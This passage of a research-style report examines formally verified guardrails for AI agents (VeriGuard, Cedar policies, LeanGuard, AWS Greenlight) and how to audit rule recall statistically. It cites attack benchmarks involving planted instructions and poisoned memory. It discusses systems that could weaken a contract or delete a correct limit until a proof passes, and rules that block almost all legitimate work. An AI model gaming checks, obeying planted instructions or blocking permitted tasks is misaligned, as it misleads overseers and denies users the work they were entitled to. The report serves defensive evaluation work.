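The original function now fails the proof. If a customer has returned a $50 item and the agent requests $80, the function returns `False` where the specification requires `True`. A system that revises its code until the proof succeeds would therefore delete the correct limit.

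A precondition can hide the same gap. If it requires `amount` to be at most `paid`, the harmful function meets even the full postcondition, because the proof covers only refunds within that limit. Larger refunds will still go through unless other software checks the precondition on every call.

### How often models write wrong specifications

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 small programming tasks in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. One task is to remove the item at a given position from a list. The precondition is that the position exists. The postcondition is that the new list is one item shorter, the items before the position are unchanged, and each later item has moved up one place.

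The benchmark includes wrong answers that a good specification must reject. For example, removing the third item from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. The wrong answer [1, 2, 4, 4] has the right length and begins correctly, so a specification that doesn't cover the items after the removed one would accept it.

With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model tested, wrote a specification that was neither too loose nor too strict 52.3% of the time. It wrote correct code 72.6% of the time and a successful proof 4.9% of the time. These figures are from 2025, and current models probably do much better, especially at proofs. But better proving ability doesn't fix a wrong specification, and it makes it easier to prove that a harmful rule meets one.

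Company policies may be harder to specify than these tasks. Ye and colleagues expanded the task descriptions by hand because some of the originals were too short and ambiguous to write a specification from.

Auditors can use the same kind of test. For the refund rule, they would list outcomes the shop would never accept, such as an $80 refund on a $50 order, and check that the specification rejects each one. This would expose the missing limit without anyone reading the formal statement, as long as the person writing the list remembers the limit.

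### VeriGuard's contracts

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, used proof to check the code that decides whether an agent may act. Their system works as follows:

1. A model reads a safety request in ordinary language and a description of the agent. It writes a Python function that allows or denies an action, and lists the arguments that the function needs.
2. A model writes the contract (the preconditions and postconditions) from the same request.
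3. A model lists ambiguities in the request. The user resolves them, or the system picks the most plausible readings if no user is available.
4. The system generates tests and revises the function until it passes or the attempts run out.
5. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets the contract. If the proof fails, the system uses the error to revise the function or the contract and tries again, up to a set number of times.

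Step 5 can change the contract, so a failed proof can later succeed because the contract got weaker. The function and the contract also come from the same request, so a model that overlooks a limit may leave it out of both. The same can happen when one model writes both a web-attack rule and its tests. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on a person confirming that the contract expresses what the user meant.

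The system still relies on a model after the proof. The proved function needs definite inputs, such as a list of email recipients, but the agent's activity may be ordinary text, so a model reads that text and fills in the arguments each time the agent acts. In an example from the system's own instructions, the text gives one recipient's email address but only the other's name, and the model is supposed to return addresses for both. The model would have to guess the second address, and the function would then approve or deny that guess, while the email might go to a different address.

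The proof covers the function's decision about its arguments, but not whether those arguments correctly describe the action. The same action can also get different verdicts if the model describes it with different arguments, so the whole system isn't deterministic even though the function is.

The researchers tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which includes instructions planted in an agent's data and false entries in its memory. They compared it with a model judge that received the same information and decided directly whether each action complied. Both reduced successful attacks to 0% with all four agents, so they differed only in how many legitimate tasks the agents completed:

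| Model running the agent | Attacks that succeed, no defense | Tasks completed, model judge | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

Formal proof may contribute little to VeriGuard's advantage. In the main test, VeriGuard stopped the offending tool call, reported the violated policy to the agent and prompted it for a new plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 38.1% of tasks when VeriGuard only blocked the action, slightly fewer than with the model judge, and 44.6% when it only stopped the tool call.

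Miculicich and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time, and they report that successful attacks had already fallen to zero before they added the proof step. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence of the proof's value, though the proof could still be useful because it covers inputs that the benchmark lacks.

On another test, of user permissions on websites, the GPT-4o version caught 99.0% of forbidden actions, and 91.3% of the actions it blocked were forbidden. The errors must come from outside the proved step, such as from a wrong contract, a misread argument or a function whose proof never succeeded.

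### Cedar policies and their two critics

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model write an agent's limits in Cedar, a language AWS created for access rules. A Cedar policy consists of `permit` and `forbid` statements, and a matching `forbid` overrides any `permit`. The researchers work for Sondera, which makes the software that enforces the policies.

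Ordinary code first lists the agent's tools and their arguments in a schema. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts rules from the agent's instructions, its tools and the written policy. Two critics examine each draft and send back corrections:

- The hard critic is ordinary software. It rejects rules with invalid syntax or arguments missing from the schema, rules that contradict each other, and rules that can never have any effect.
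- The soft critic is a pair of Gemini 2.5 Flash calls. One judges whether the rules match the meaning of the instructions, and the other checks that judgement.

The hard critic's findings are reliable but limited, much like NOMOS's checks for structural defects. The hard critic would accept a refund rule with no limit, because such a rule is valid Cedar. Only the soft critic can detect the omission, and it is a model that may misread the policy in the same way as the author. Mondl and colleagues describe the finished policies as formally verified, but they don't prove that the rules match the written policy.

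The first rule in the finished set permits every action, and the others forbid particular ones. So if the model overlooks a requirement, the agent can do whatever that requirement was meant to prevent.

### Blocking almost every write

Mondl and colleagues tested the rules on MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks for an assistant that handles medical records. The benchmark had no safety policy, so they used one from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2 drafted 50 of the policy's 88 requirements, and an automated analysis of possible hazards produced the other 38.

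The study replayed recorded runs of the 300 tasks with three sets of tools and counted the runs that the Cedar rules would have blocked. A write is a tool call that adds something to a patient's record, such as a test result or a prescription.

| Agent's tools | Runs with a write attempt | Of those, blocked | Other runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web requests | 89 | 89 | 2 |
| A separate tool for each kind of request | 84 | 79 | 94 |
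| The separate tools with hand-written limits | 86 | 85 | 82 |

These are the benchmark's original tasks, and Hong and colleagues note that none is designed to provoke a violation. The Cedar rules still blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write anything. Mondl and colleagues present this as strong coverage of the policy, but it might equally mean that the rules almost always prevented the assistant from doing its job.

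Many of the refusals came from two rules, each of which fired 416 times, more often than any other rule. Both check that the agent has restated the patient's identity and received the user's explicit confirmation before any write, as the policy requires. If agents were trying to write to medical records without asking, these refusals were correct.

The agents could have asked the user, because Hong and colleagues added a simulated user to the benchmark and gave it the patient details needed for authorization. According to comments in the Cedar rules, the hand-written version also has a tool that shows the user those details and waits for the reply "CONFIRM". But neither study reports how often agents asked or how often the user agreed.

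The 253 runs may therefore have been blocked for several reasons. The agent may never have asked for confirmation. It may have tried to write too early, then asked, received confirmation and tried again, but one refusal appears to be enough to count the whole run as blocked. Or the user may have confirmed in words that the software didn't recognize. Only the last case is a false alarm about confirmation, and the published counts don't separate it from the others.

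Other rules look too strict. One blocks any order for a test or referral that states a priority other than "stat", the medical term for immediate, and it fired 280 times. Another blocks "stat" orders unless the user asked for urgency. Together they block a routine order whether the agent marks it routine or "stat". The hard critic's search for contradictions would miss this conflict, because a "stat" order satisfies both rules when the user asked for urgency. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the "stat" requirement from the server code that Hong and colleagues wrote for their study, not from the policy, to make the comparison with their hand-written limits fairer.

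Another rule blocks every tool call if the last one returned an error. The policy does require the agent to stop and report errors, but in live use a blocked agent can't make the successful call that would clear the error. Unless something else resets the record, one failed lookup would disable all its tools.

Rules like this probably explain the last column of the table. Mondl and colleagues say that Cedar can't block a run without a write attempt, but their totals include 178 such runs.

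A high block rate can't show that a policy is right, because a single rule forbidding all writes would have blocked all 259 runs and scored higher than the Cedar rules. Mondl and colleagues chose to measure coverage rather than whether the agent could still complete its tasks. To distinguish the Cedar rules from a ban on all writes, an auditor would have to check a sample of the refused writes against the written policy, or run the agent live and count how many permitted tasks it finishes.

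The Cedar rules may also have missed some violations. On general web requests, the hand-written limits identified violations in 117 of 300 runs (39%), while the Cedar rules blocked 91. If both studies used the same runs, the Cedar rules passed at least 26 that the hand-written limits flagged. Some of these may not be real violations, because Hong and colleagues also counted a run as unsafe when the agent couldn't supply the information needed for a check.

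### Twenty-three rules written by hand

Hong and colleagues set aside 31 of the 88 requirements, some because they applied to the whole system rather than the agent. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 34 of the other 57, and wrote limits for 23 of those 34. The benchmark already enforced one of the remaining 11. The other ten needed medical knowledge the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for particular drugs.

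Mondl and colleagues write that their rules cover more of the policy than these 23, but they don't give a number. Their published files contain 19 `forbid` rules traced to the policy and 20 copied from Hong and colleagues' server code. These counts don't support the claim, though it may still be true because one rule can cover several requirements.

Hong and colleagues also measured whether the agent could still complete its tasks under the limits. GPT-5 completed 67% of the medical tasks with the hand-written limits, 59% with the same tools but no limits, and 64% with general web requests. The recorded conversations suggest that the limits helped because refusals came with an explanation, which let the agent correct its mistake instead of finishing with a wrong result.

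The 23 limits leave most of the policy unenforced, and the reported violation rate of 0% covers only those 23. But there is evidence that the agent can still do its job under these limits, and there is no such evidence for the Cedar rules.

Turning some requirements into specifications changes their meaning. For example, one airline policy forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that code could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly "compensation". A verifier could prove that a program follows this version, but the program would refuse a customer who wrote "I'd like some money back for the delay".

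### LeanGuard's theorem

LeanGuard checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean before the call runs. For the airline, retail and telecom tasks that the NOMOS researchers also drew on, a model drafted rules from the written policies and people corrected them by hand. The result was 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. LeanGuard allows a call only if all of the following are true:

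- At least one rule permits the call.
- The call meets every requirement that applies to it.
- No rule forbids the call.
- The software can evaluate all these rules without an error.

A call fails if no rule permits it or if it has missing data. The rules can also refer to earlier events. For example, a rule can require the agent to look up an order before changing it.

*LEANGUARD* defines mathematically what each kind of rule means. Its central theorem is that whenever the program that applies the rules allows a call, the call satisfies the policy under those definitions. This rules out bugs such as the program mishandling "the customer has confirmed since the last change". The theorem holds for any policy written in the language, including one without a refund limit.

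To conclude that an agent can't break a company's policy, one has to assume several further things:

- The Lean rules express the policy correctly.
- The software that reads the company's database reports it accurately.
- Every call that matters passes through LeanGuard.
- The records of customers' consent are correct.

In the experiments, a separate model produced the consent records by simulating a confirmation screen, and it made mistakes. In one case, the recorded approval left out a payment limit the customer had set.

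The researchers tested five Qwen models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, most of them small by current standards. Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With LeanGuard they carried out none, as the design guarantees. The share of completed tasks fell from 72.7% without LeanGuard to 70.9% when LeanGuard explained its refusals, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell to 68.9% when LeanGuard refused without explanation, which is harder to attribute to chance.

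### Violations that a judge still flags

The researchers also had the largest Qwen model judge whether the agents had broken the original written policies. It flagged 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5% with LeanGuard and explanations. The latter were 88 conversations containing 97 flagged calls, all of which LeanGuard had allowed.

| What the judge objected to | Flagged calls |
|---|---|
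| Consent, where the Lean rules require it | 38 |
| Something the Lean rules decide using facts that the judge couldn't see | 22 |
| The order in which the agent handled requests | 14 |
| Transferring the customer to a person | 11 |
| Consent, where the Lean rules don't require it | 7 |
| A call that only reads data | 3 |
| Other | 2 |

In the 22 cases involving hidden facts, the judge was probably wrong. It objected to 18 activations of phone service abroad, for example, although the phone company's records showed that the line was abroad. The 38 disputes about consent are less clear, because both the judge and the model that recorded consent can make mistakes.

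Other flags reveal gaps in the Lean rules. The written policies limit when an agent may transfer a customer to a person and how much extra data it may add to a phone plan in total. The Lean rules cover neither limit, even though people had reviewed the rules. Some flags are mistakes, since the written policies don't regulate the order in which an agent handles requests.

The judge is unreliable but useful for finding things to check, as in the audit of NOMOS's reference rules. A proof can't find them, because it takes the rules as given.

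### The cost of a read-only policy

The researchers also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The rules let the agent read the customer's records and public data but did not authorize it to change anything. Direct attacks put the harmful instruction in the agent's own task.

| Tasks | Legitimate tasks completed, no guard | With LeanGuard | Direct attacks that succeed, no guard | With LeanGuard |
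|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0% | 64.3% | 0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0% | 35.6% | 0% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |
| All seven areas | 53.1% | 12.5% | 57.9% | 5.9% |

The telecom result is the most encouraging because legitimate tasks there rarely require changing the records. In travel and finance, the rules stopped every direct attack but also every legitimate task. The researchers acknowledge that a policy that allowed legitimate changes would provide weaker protection.

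Of the 1,918 legitimate tasks that agents completed only without LeanGuard, 992 failed with it because the rules did not allow the agent to register a patient. Another 810 failed because the agent had no authority or approval for a change such as a booking or a trade. The theorem held throughout because the rules forbade those calls and LeanGuard correctly blocked them.

When LeanGuard refuses a call, a search program can look for a similar call that the rules allow and prove that they allow it. In a test on 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, the search found an acceptable change for 88. In 64 of these, the change was to send a refund to the original payment method. The search takes a few milliseconds and needs no model, but the test took place only after the conversations had ended, so it doesn't show how much the search would help a live agent.

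### AWS Greenlight

AWS began offering a related service, Greenlight, as a preview in December 2026. A year earlier, it had announced Policy, a feature that runs outside an agent's code and blocks unauthorized actions (*Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents*, 2025). Greenlight also helps users write and check the rules.

*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts policies from materials a company selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Automated reasoning, which uses logic to check all cases at once, then checks the policies for conflicting rules and for ways an agent could exceed its approved access. Before accepting a change, staff can see which recorded calls it would block. Once they approve the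 policies, Greenlight enforces them outside the agent, so the agent can't alter them. Greenlight denies access to tools and websites by default.

Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, adds that the service looks for risky combinations of access. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email might pass a separate check on each tool, but it could use the two together to send the records to an outsider. NOMOS's rule-by-rule checks would miss such problems.

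The preview of blocked calls addresses the main weakness of the Cedar study. If a proposed rule would have stopped nearly every write last month, staff will see that before it takes effect. But the preview can't show calls that no agent has made yet, and someone still has to decide which of the blocked calls were legitimate.

According to AWS's *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, a press release in Chinese, Greenlight is founded on mathematical proof and ensures that agents always stay within set boundaries. Even if that is true, a company using Greenlight has to set the right boundaries. Automated reasoning can detect a conflict between two refund limits, but it can't detect a missing limit if nobody has stated that refunds should have one. A model that drafts rules from logs may also treat refunds over the limit as normal if agents have often exceeded it in the past.

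Pogorelec gives no figures for how often the drafted policies are wrong. The named early users, including Delta Air Lines and the mortgage technology firm LoanLogics, have mostly described their plans for the service, so there is no evidence from real use yet.

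## How much testing a rule needs: a worked audit

In an invented example, the results of an audit can be compared with the truth. Suppose a company's policy is to hold any invoice for $1,000 or more that requests payment into an account the company hasn't paid before. A language model turns the policy into this rule:

```
def hold(amount, account_known):
    return amount >= 1000 and not account_known
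```

The company receives 100 fraudulent invoices in a year. The rule holds 2,000 invoices, 80 of them fraudulent, and lets a million through, including the other 20 frauds. Its recall is 80%, but the auditor doesn't know that.

In 15 of the 20 missed frauds, scanning software misread the account number and matched it to a known one. The source model would have noticed the unfamiliar account if it had read the invoice itself. In the other five, established suppliers billed for goods they never delivered. Nothing on those invoices looked wrong, so the source model would have missed them too.

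### Known harmful cases

The auditor first runs the rule on 300 fraudulent invoices from an insurer's collection, and it holds them all. If the rule misses a share *p* of such invoices, its chance of catching *n* random ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explains this formula to surgeons, along with the statistician Hanley's shortcut that the limit is close to 3/*n* for more than about 30 cases. The paper applies the shortcut to published series of keyhole operations, none of which reported a blood-vessel injury that caused death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the true risk ranges from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

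*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a version that works at other confidence levels. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Harmful cases, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate, 95% confidence | Highest plausible miss rate, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 34.8% | 48.2% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% |

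RuleForge's tests include seven malicious requests, so even a perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate of about 35%.

If the rule misses one case, the auditor needs 473 cases, instead of 299, to support a 1% limit at 95% confidence. If someone repairs the rule after the miss, the auditor has to start again with new cases, because the repaired rule was written to pass the old ones. The limit also applies only to the cases as a whole. If the 300 cases consist of five kinds of fraud with 60 cases each, the rule could still miss nearly 5% of any one kind.

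An upper limit on a rule's miss rate is different from a best estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) recommends combining the test result with what is already known, and warns that deliberately cautious figures can make later decisions worse. Suppose half of the model's earlier rules missed 1% of frauds and the other half missed 30%. After a new rule passes seven tests, the chance that it belongs to the 30% group falls from 50% to about 8%, and its expected miss rate is 3.4%. This is much lower than the 35% upper limit, but the estimate is only as reliable as the record of earlier rules.

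All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent and resemble future ones. If the 300 frauds came from 30 campaigns, each with ten nearly identical invoices, they would count as only about 30 cases, and the limit would be 9.5%. Ma and colleagues describe the same problem for correlated software tests.

In this audit, the cases don't resemble the company's own frauds. The insurer's invoices are electronic files with typed account numbers, so they contain no scanning errors. The collection also contains only frauds that somebody noticed. The auditor is 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, but the true rate is 20%.

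### Sampling what the rule let through

To find misses among the company's own invoices, the auditor has to look at the million that the rule let through. A random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.2 of the 20 missed frauds on average and would have an 82% chance of containing none. Finding none would still be consistent with about 300 misses in the million, which would put the rule's recall as low as 21%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to check about 139,000 invoices.

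*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes this problem and ways to reduce it by concentrating labelling where it is most informative. One is stratified sampling, which divides the items into groups (strata) and samples some more heavily than others.

Suppose the auditor has the source model read the million invoices, and the model marks 10,000 as suspicious, including the 15 frauds with misread account numbers. The auditor checks 5,000 of the suspicious invoices and 5,000 of the other 990,000, and finds eight frauds, all in the suspicious group. Each invoice checked in that group stands for two, so the estimate is 16 missed frauds. Treating the 10,000 checked invoices as an ordinary random sample would have given 800.

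The same weighting works with more than two groups. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) used it to check a program that looks for people who appear in both the training and test data of face-recognition systems. The researchers divided the program's matches into six bands by similarity, checked extra matches in the two bands nearest the cutoff, where they expected the most mistakes, and weighted each band's result by its size.

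The chance of selection can also vary from item to item. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views going to content that breaks its policies. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and a risk score from another model. The estimate then divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so an item with a one-in-1,000 chance counts 1,000 times. For the same number of labels, using the risk score put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample.

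Relying on the risk score too heavily can make an estimate worse. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the score cut the width of the confidence interval by 46%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than with moderate use, because a few violations with low scores then had a large effect on the estimate whenever they were sampled.

Labelling mistakes matter more when harm is rare. If a reviewer wrongly labels one in 1,000 genuine invoices as fraudulent, 10,000 checks will produce about ten false reports of fraud. A random sample of that size would contain only 0.2 real frauds on average, so a second person should confirm every apparent miss.

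### When the source model chooses where to look

With the stratified sample, the auditor found the misread account numbers efficiently but was very unlikely to find the five frauds involving undelivered goods. The source model had not marked them as suspicious, so they were among the other 990,000 invoices, of which the auditor checked only one in 198. Finding no misses there would be consistent with as many as 590, which is higher than the limit from a simple random sample. Concentrating on suspicious invoices helps the auditor find misses but leaves fewer checks for ruling them out elsewhere.

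If the auditor had sampled only the suspicious group, the result would have given no information about inherited errors. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to find pregnant women in police reports of road crashes, notes a similar limit in its own validation. It checked a sample of reports that an earlier step had selected, so its error rates apply only to those reports.

Statistical correction can't recover failures that a model never flags. The model judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which monitored agents carrying out transactions, recognized only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge flags 10% of conversations, a standard correction puts the true rate at 29% to 56%, depending on how often the judge raises false alarms. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, so there were no flags to base a correction on.

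Pinterest's method gives every item at least a small chance of selection, including items with a low risk score or none. This keeps the estimate unbiased, although the sample will usually miss rare violations among those items. In the simulation, making the risk score less accurate barely changed the average estimate but widened the confidence interval by up to 63%.

A more efficient remedy is to define some groups using information that the source model didn't have. Suppose 2,000 of the unheld invoices have no matching delivery in the warehouse's records, and these include all five frauds that the model missed. Checking a random 1,000 of these invoices would give a 97% chance of finding at least one of the frauds.

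### Estimating the total with a second detector

The auditor can also compare the rule with a separate way of finding fraud. Suppose the warehouse's own checks uncover 50 of the year's frauds, and the rule caught 40 of them. If those 50 are typical, the rule catches about 80% of all frauds. It caught 80 frauds in total, so there were about 100 that year.

This method is called capture–recapture, and biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many in a second catch already have marks. If the catches contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ animals, and *m* appear in both, the estimated population is:

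*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

This gives an estimated total of 80 × 50 / 40 = 100 frauds. Together, the rule and the warehouse found 90 different frauds, so about ten remain undiscovered. With counts this small, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 90 to 109.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several versions of the method on NASA inspections of documents with known defects. Each inspector's list of defects counted as one catch. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none of the versions was accurate enough to use. One reason is that some defects are easier to find than others, and the easy ones appear on everyone's list, which inflates the overlap.

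The same thing can happen with two detectors. Suppose that 30 of the 100 frauds involve undelivered goods, and that the second detector is a language model that reads invoices instead of a check against deliveries. Neither detector can see those 30. If each performs as before on the other 70, the results are as follows:

| | No shared blind spot | 30 frauds invisible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the rule | 80 | 56 |
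| Caught by the second detector | 50 | 35 |
| Caught by both | 40 | 28 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 70 |
| True total | 100 | 100 |
| Estimated recall of the rule | 80% | 80% |
| True recall of the rule | 80% | 56% |

Nothing in the second set of counts reveals the problem. The auditor would conclude that seven frauds remained undiscovered, when there were 37.

A moderate correlation between the detectors' mistakes is enough to cause this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the rate of shared errors is:

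*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In the second scenario, the rule misses 44% of frauds, the other detector misses 65%, and both miss the same 37%, which gives a correlation of about 0.35. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same false statements, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. Pairing models from different families hardly changed how often both accepted a false statement (9.8% against 8.9%), because each model's own error rate also mattered.

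Adding more models may not help much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect this on fewer than one item in the whole test.

A detector that relies on different evidence can help far more. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture–recapture to count AI agents' actions that were missing from every log. In the main experiment, Theodoro repeatedly shut down the software that delivered two of the logs. The third source of evidence, the system's final state, showed what the agents had changed.

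The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs with all three sources, but in only 10 with just the two logs. The two-log estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. The difference is unusually large because both logs lost records during the same outages. Theodoro excluded 23 of the 300 planned runs, and counting those as failures would lower the three-source result to 269 of 300.

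In simulations, Theodoro found several ways the method can fail without any sign in its output. One is incorrect matching of records. Different invoices can look alike, so the auditor should match frauds by invoice number. The method can also fail when losses fall more heavily on actions that the remaining source can't record. A 20% increase in such losses cut the share of intervals containing the true number from about 95% to 19%, while the intervals barely widened.

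Detectors that specialize in different things cause the opposite error. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) discusses an attempt to count citations within a body of work by searching for labels and for names. Authors tend to use one or the other, so the two searches found few of the same citations, which inflated the estimate. If the rule caught mainly fraud involving fake suppliers and the warehouse caught mainly fraud involving real ones, the auditor would overestimate the amount of fraud.

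### Testing the tests

The company also has a set of tests to run whenever someone edits the rule, and the auditor needs to know whether they would catch a mistake. Mutation testing checks this by making small, deliberate changes to the rule and running the tests on each altered version, called a mutant. *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models* (2025) explains that a test "kills" a mutant by failing on it, and that a mutant that survives suggests a gap in the tests.

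Suppose there are three tests:

- An invoice for $5,000 to an unknown account: hold.
- An invoice for $5,000 to a known account: pay.
- An invoice for $200 to a known account: pay.

| Change to the rule | Result with three tests | Extra test that kills the mutant |
|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | Survives | $1,000, unknown account: hold |
| 1000 becomes 4000 | Survives | $1,000, unknown account: hold |
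| Delete the condition on the amount | Survives | $999, unknown account: pay |
| Delete the condition on the account | Killed | – |
| `and` becomes `or` | Killed | – |
| Remove `not` | Killed | – |

The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, leaving out any that behave exactly like the original. Here it is 50%, and two more tests raise it to 100%. The original three tests already ran every line of the rule, so line coverage would have missed the gaps. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which tests ran every line and branch of a program but killed only 4% of the mutants. It also notes that models tend to write tests with values well away from a limit, and two of the three tests above would need to change for that reason.

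A language model can produce mutants that are harder to catch. Kiele and Saad (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, gave a model a correct program and its tests, and asked for a faulty version that would still pass them. On two standard collections of programming tasks, 87.7% and 79.1% of the attempts passed the original tests but failed a more thorough set. An auditor could use the same approach on a safety rule and add a test for each faulty version that the existing tests miss.

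The method also works on software that checks rules. *Text2NGAC* (2026) altered access policies that models had extracted from text, to see whether a checking program would detect the changes. The program missed every alteration of one kind. After it was corrected, it caught all of them and rejected no unaltered policies. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) altered the software that applies an agent's policy and checked whether two separately written versions would then give different results. One alteration, for example, deleted a condition from a rule that blocks actions.

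Mutation scores are a reasonable guide to which tests are better at finding real mistakes. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found a strong correlation when it compared tests written by different models. But tests with a perfect score for the invoice rule still wouldn't reveal any of the 20 missed frauds. Whether the account is known is an input in the tests, so they skip the scanner that misread 15 account numbers. Mutation testing also changes only the existing conditions, so it can't reveal that the rule lacks one about deliveries.

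### A trial without blocking

Before the rule starts holding invoices, the company can run it on live invoices and only record which ones it would have held. Replaying old records is quicker, but this trial also tests the connection to the scanner and the payment system, and uses invoices that nobody had seen when the rule was written.

In four weeks, the company would receive about 77,000 invoices and the rule would flag about 154. Staff can check all 154, which gives a good idea of how many false alarms to expect. The trial is much less useful for finding misses, since only one or two missed frauds would arrive in that time, and someone would still have to notice them.

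The false alarm rate depends on what the harmless inputs look like, so live traffic matters for measuring it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector that ranked a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the detector was set to catch about 80% of them, only 7.6% of its alerts were real. That share was 11.7% when the harmless cases were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all chosen to resemble attacks.

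During the trial and afterwards, the company should record every time the rule fires, along with the version of the rule and the data it received. A rule that holds 2,000 invoices a year fires about 38 times a week, so a week with no holds almost certainly means that something has broken. A gap is harder to interpret when the rule fires less often. A rule that fires three times a month on average has a 5% chance of not firing in a given month. The company can check such a rule by regularly sending a marked test invoice through the live system.

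### When to audit again

A fixed rule's miss rate can rise because its inputs change. Suppose that next year 10% of frauds are of a new kind that the rule can't detect. Even if it misses only 1% of the old kinds, its overall miss rate will be about 11%.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly rules written by language models decay. Saul and colleagues' malware rules performed well on programs from later months, but less well on new families of malware. An auditor should therefore measure recall separately for kinds of attack that appeared after the rule was written, since overall recall can stay high even when the rule misses many of them.

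The company should also repeat parts of the audit after certain changes:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner or invoice format | The rule receives wrong or missing data | Live test invoices, a trial, and a sample of unheld invoices |
| New payment software | Some payments no longer pass through the rule | A comparison of payments made with invoices checked |
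| The limit falls from $1,000 to $500 | The rule and its tests keep the old limit | Mutation tests, and known frauds between $500 and $1,000 |
| A new kind of fraud | The rule has no condition for it | Known cases of that kind, and a sample chosen to find more |

Replacing an AI agent can also call for a new audit of the rules that limit it, because a guard that helps one agent can hurt another, as Kang and colleagues found in their tests.

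The audit methods can change too. When Pinterest updates its risk model, it runs the old and new versions side by side to check that they lead to similar estimates. It also retests its content-labeling model after each update, and sometimes relabels old samples under a new policy to keep the figures comparable. If the estimate suddenly moves, it labels the same items again and has experts check the most influential ones before treating the change as real. A jump in the invoice rule's estimated misses could likewise come from more fraud, a broken scanner or a stricter reviewer, and only the first two would call for changes to the company's defenses.
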